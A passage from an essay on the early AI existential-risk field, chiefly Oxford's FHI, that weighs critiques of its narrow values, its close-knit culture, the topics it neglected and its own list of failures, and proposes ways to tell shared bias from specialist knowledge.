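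Some colleagues thought Bostrom's 1996 email containing a racial slur also damaged FHI's reputation. The email is not evidence of a mistake in any forecast or model. After he published it in 2023, it may have affected who wanted to work with FHI, but by then FHI could no longer hire anyone.

### Values that few people share

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) makes a more detailed case. Cremer and Kemp posted an earlier version online in December 2021. Cremer was then at FHI and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to that version's page (Cremer and Kemp, 2021).

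Cremer and Kemp call the founding outlook the "techno-utopian approach". It combines transhumanism and total utilitarianism with strong longtermism, the view that the best choice is sometimes the one with the best expected effect on the far future, even at some cost to people now. To show how unusual this combination is, they cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge actions by their results and only some of whom are total utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men. Cremer and Kemp admit nobody knows how many people in the wider population would accept transhumanist ideas.

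Their clearest example is Bostrom's later definition of existential risk, from 2013, which counts a failure to reach "technological maturity" (roughly as much economic productivity and control over nature as is physically feasible) as an existential catastrophe. Under this definition, a billion years of people living sustainably and fairly without much new technology would be in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, though most people would probably disagree.

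Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be right, but they object to relying on it alone when the decisions affect everyone. Fear of extinction can also be used to justify dangerous policies. For example, the threat of sudden nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. They also think the approach makes researchers too quick to assume that nobody can stop a technology. Their counterexample is the 1976 treaty against using weather modification as a weapon, which seems to have discouraged further research. Sotala and Yampolskiy could have considered more such cases when they dismissed a ban on AI, though the treaty is an imperfect comparison because few companies stood to make money from weather warfare.

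They also argue that no other approach has had much influence. By May 2021, two papers by Bostrom had 1,046 citations between them, while a 2018 paper with an alternative framework had 24. They call this comparison imperfect. It exaggerates the gap because Bostrom's papers were much older. His papers averaged about 39 citations each per year, and the 2018 paper about 8.

One defence is that somebody has to start. That was the point of the gardening method Sandberg describes, in which FHI opened up neglected topics for others to take over. A citizens' assembly could hardly have debated AI races in 2005, before anyone had described how such a race might work. This is a good reason for a small group to raise a question, but a weaker one for the same group to advise governments on the answer, as FHI was doing by 2014.

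Another defence is that many of the field's conclusions do not depend on its values.

| Conclusion | Values it depends on |
|---|---|
| Developers in a close race may take fewer precautions | Hardly any, since this is a claim about behaviour |
| Human extinction would be terrible | Almost any, as Cremer and Kemp largely agree |
| Extinction would be enormously worse than a disaster that killed 90% of people | Great concern for people who do not exist yet |
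| A world that gave up new technology for good would be an existential catastrophe | A belief that a highly advanced civilisation would be far more valuable than ours |

AI strategy is worthwhile even without the field's unusual values, but its priority over work on other catastrophes is then harder to defend. If only the eight billion or so people alive today count, cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would still save 80 million lives in expectation, which is ample reason to study AI if AI could kill everyone. But a disaster that killed 90% of people would cause 7.2 billion deaths, so extinction would be only about 11% worse. Preventing a severe pandemic or a famine after a nuclear war would therefore be nearly as important as preventing extinction, if the risks were equally likely and equally easy to reduce.

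As Bostrom's arguments about delay showed, people who count only those now alive have more reason to hurry to develop advanced technology than people who also count future generations. Longtermism does count against giving up such technology forever, as Cremer and Kemp point out, but it also favours waiting until the technology is safe.

Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of how bad they would be. This would be easy and useful, because a reader could then accept an estimate of the chance of extinction without also accepting a particular view of posthumans. They also want panels of ordinary citizens to judge the field's recommendations. They cite mathematical and computer models in which a diverse group solves problems better than a more uniform group whose members are individually more skilled. Real panels might be less independent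 than the groups in those models, because in a new subject they would have to learn the facts from the same few experts.

### A close-knit community

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examines how people in AI safety organise themselves. According to a summary by CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, the researchers studied four parts of the field: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", meaning people who share values and ways of producing knowledge.

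*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study by Ahmed and colleagues as an ethnography, meaning they observed the community's practices. It says they found close networks, shared jargon, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a small group with a large influence on policy. It also says they identified a risk of monoculture, in which everyone reasons the same way.

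Part of the study concerns later events, such as the large sums the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed to these causes in 2022. But the forums and the forecasting go back well before 2017, to LessWrong and to the poll FHI ran at its own conference in 2011. The jargon also predates 2017. In October 2014 Daniel Dewey made a bingo game from phrases and activities common at FHI, and Sandberg reproduces his own board as it stood after a week of play.

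Sandberg also mentions that FHI's short contracts had the side effect of keeping only people who truly loved its kind of intellectual work. Those who stayed were probably dedicated colleagues, but people who doubted the premises of the work may have been among the first to leave.

Jargon and close networks do not make a field wrong, though, since particle physicists have both. Ahmed and colleagues explain how the community formed and spread its ideas, which does not show whether its forecasts or models were sound. Its members also disagreed about a good deal. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for weeks over takeoff, and the critics who met MIRI in 2013 thought most of its strategy was mistaken.

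Researchers in the field also corrected one another's work, though slowly. An error in Armstrong and Sotala's spreadsheet remained for four years before Grace, who also worked in the field, found it. More readers from outside the field might have found it sooner.

Recent research on the community gives a mixed picture. *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture* draws on interviews with 17 specialists and reports more opposition to standard views than expected, although many interviewees held those views. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky and describes safety and ethics as having separate intellectual traditions. Its network analysis of more than 6,000 papers found that researchers in each field were linked mostly to others in the same field. These studies cannot show what the much smaller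 field was like before 2017, but the second suggests that a division between the two groups has lasted.

Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, report the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", and attribute this partly to the rationalist culture that grew up around LessWrong. They also report the complaint that only a minority of people at FHI and MIRI had a background in technical AI research, so some of their concepts might not fit real systems. Yudkowsky's suggestion in 2013 that neural networks had "lost" is the kind of mistake one would expect from such a group. But Campos and Schiff also note that safety researchers still use many of the early terms, such as "alignment" and "corrigibility" (an AI's willingness to let people correct it). The terms may have lasted because they are useful, or because later researchers learned the subject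 from the same books and blogs.

Some of the field's separation from academia was deliberate. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual ecosystem, people worried about existential risk avoided academia's drawbacks but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. This was truer of MIRI than of FHI, whose staff published in journals and whose hiring panels included outside academics, at least in the early years.

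*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* recommends that researchers publish their materials and document their work so that outsiders can challenge it. That would have helped in 2013, when some of the arguments behind MIRI's strategy existed only in Yudkowsky's and Shulman's heads.

### The topics that got little attention

Before 2017, strategy researchers wrote little about unemployment, discrimination or the power of large companies. *Whose Safety?* argues that the effects of this gap persist. Leading AI companies now publish frameworks that specify which dangers require them to act, and these frameworks leave out harms to black people.

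Beard and Torres report a related argument by Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and researcher, who distinguishes "sexy" from "unsexy" risks. Sexy risks, such as an asteroid or a rogue AI, fit into a single discipline, strike suddenly and support flattering ideas about human ingenuity. Unsexy risks build up slowly, cross many disciplines and result from ordinary behaviour. Her examples include soil erosion, overfishing, mass unemployment and overpopulation. Kuhlemann also campaigns on population, so her list reflects her own interests too, but she is probably right that researchers find some dangers more exciting than others.

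The usual defence is that other people were already working on these problems. Sandberg writes that FHI thought many worthy topics were "best left to others", and tried to work where a little extra effort would help most. Campos and Schiff describe AI ethics as a movement that grew from the 2000s out of concern about autonomous weapons, lost jobs and algorithmic bias. It has been unusually successful with governments, whose documents on AI very often include long sections on ethics, so a few more people working on it at Oxford might have added little.

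FHI did not ignore jobs altogether. It housed the programme that produced Frey and Osborne's estimate of how many jobs automation might threaten. Sandberg considers that estimate widely misunderstood. Another alternative within the field was the framework Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh proposed in 2014 for judging when environmental damage might push humanity past a point of no return. Beard and Torres regard it as an early example of the third wave, though few people have developed it.

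The defence is weaker for corporate power, because corporate power affects the questions that researchers did study. The teams in the 2013 race model have no investors, customers or employees who might resign. Three years later, Bostrom's paper on openness considered commercial incentives, but much of the earlier work assumed that a government or a small, altruistic team would build advanced AI. Large companies now lead the race, and someone who studied monopolies or labour relations might have asked earlier how such companies would behave.

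Discrimination might also have been useful to study. A hiring program that learns an employer's old prejudices from its records may be doing something its designers did not want. That is a small alignment failure, and alignment researchers had few real examples to study before 2017. The boundary between discrimination and AI safety has lasted anyway. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) notes that even Wikipedia's article on AI safety, which defines the field broadly as preventing accidents, misuse and other harm, goes on to single out existential risk.

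### FHI's own list of failures

In the "Where we failed" section of his final report on FHI, Sandberg lists the neglect of university politics and serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of Oxford. He thinks FHI's staff misjudged how people would take their messages and should have found friendly colleagues to act as translators. He also thinks FHI kept its informal structure for too long as it grew, and somewhat failed to add structure without slowing everything down or delegating too little.

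All of these are failures of organisation. The list includes no mistaken research conclusions, neglected topics or points of view that FHI lacked. Sandberg warns that his account is biased, and an insider would probably notice a bad relationship with the faculty more easily than an assumption that all his colleagues shared.

He does discuss diversity, though as part of what FHI did well. He valued people from varied backgrounds and disciplines, but writes that Oxford in effect required conventional academic careers, which in some cases practically blocked FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups. Beard and Torres describe the whole field as overwhelmingly white, male, able-bodied and English-speaking, and add that they partly fit this profile themselves. MIRI did not have to follow Oxford's rules, so comparing its staff with FHI's could help show how much those rules mattered.

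It is less clear how a more varied staff would have changed the research. Beard and Torres cite a 2015 reanalysis of 40 studies, which found that when a utilitarian judgement conflicted with a moral rule, men favoured the utilitarian judgement more strongly than women did. They suggest that a field with more women might rely less on calculation. But an average difference between men and women in general is weak evidence about the people who would choose to study existential risk.

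### How to tell bias from specialisation

Specialists can be hard to tell apart from people with a shared bias, since both know things that others don't and disagree with them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that only 21% of the AI experts surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would have similar reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Experts who were familiar with such concepts tended to be more concerned about AI, and the paper suggests that many sceptics don't know the arguments. But people who are already worried are also more likely to read about them.

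An experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers could randomly split a group of AI experts in two, give one half the best arguments for concern and the other half the best objections, then compare their opinions. If neither set of arguments changed many minds, unfamiliarity would be a poor explanation. If the arguments did change minds, this would show that they were persuasive, but not that they were correct.

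Old forecasts are a better test of who was right. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, attendees of the conferences on general AI gave a median date of 2040 for an even chance of human-level AI, while the most-cited researchers gave 2050. If human-level AI arrives before 2045, the attendees' median will have been closer. That one result would prove little, but the two groups and their critics also made many smaller predictions that someone could score. If a group shared a bias, its errors should mostly be in the same direction and larger than those of outsiders who predicted the same things at the same time.

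Records of the field's decisions might show whether it chose the right topics, which forecasts can't do. The Future of Life Institute received about 300 applications for its 2015 grants. If reviewers gave high scores to proposals on discrimination or corporate power and the institute still rejected them, that would be evidence of bias among the people who selected the grants. If hardly anyone submitted such a proposal, the range of topics narrowed earlier, when people with those interests decided the field was not for them.
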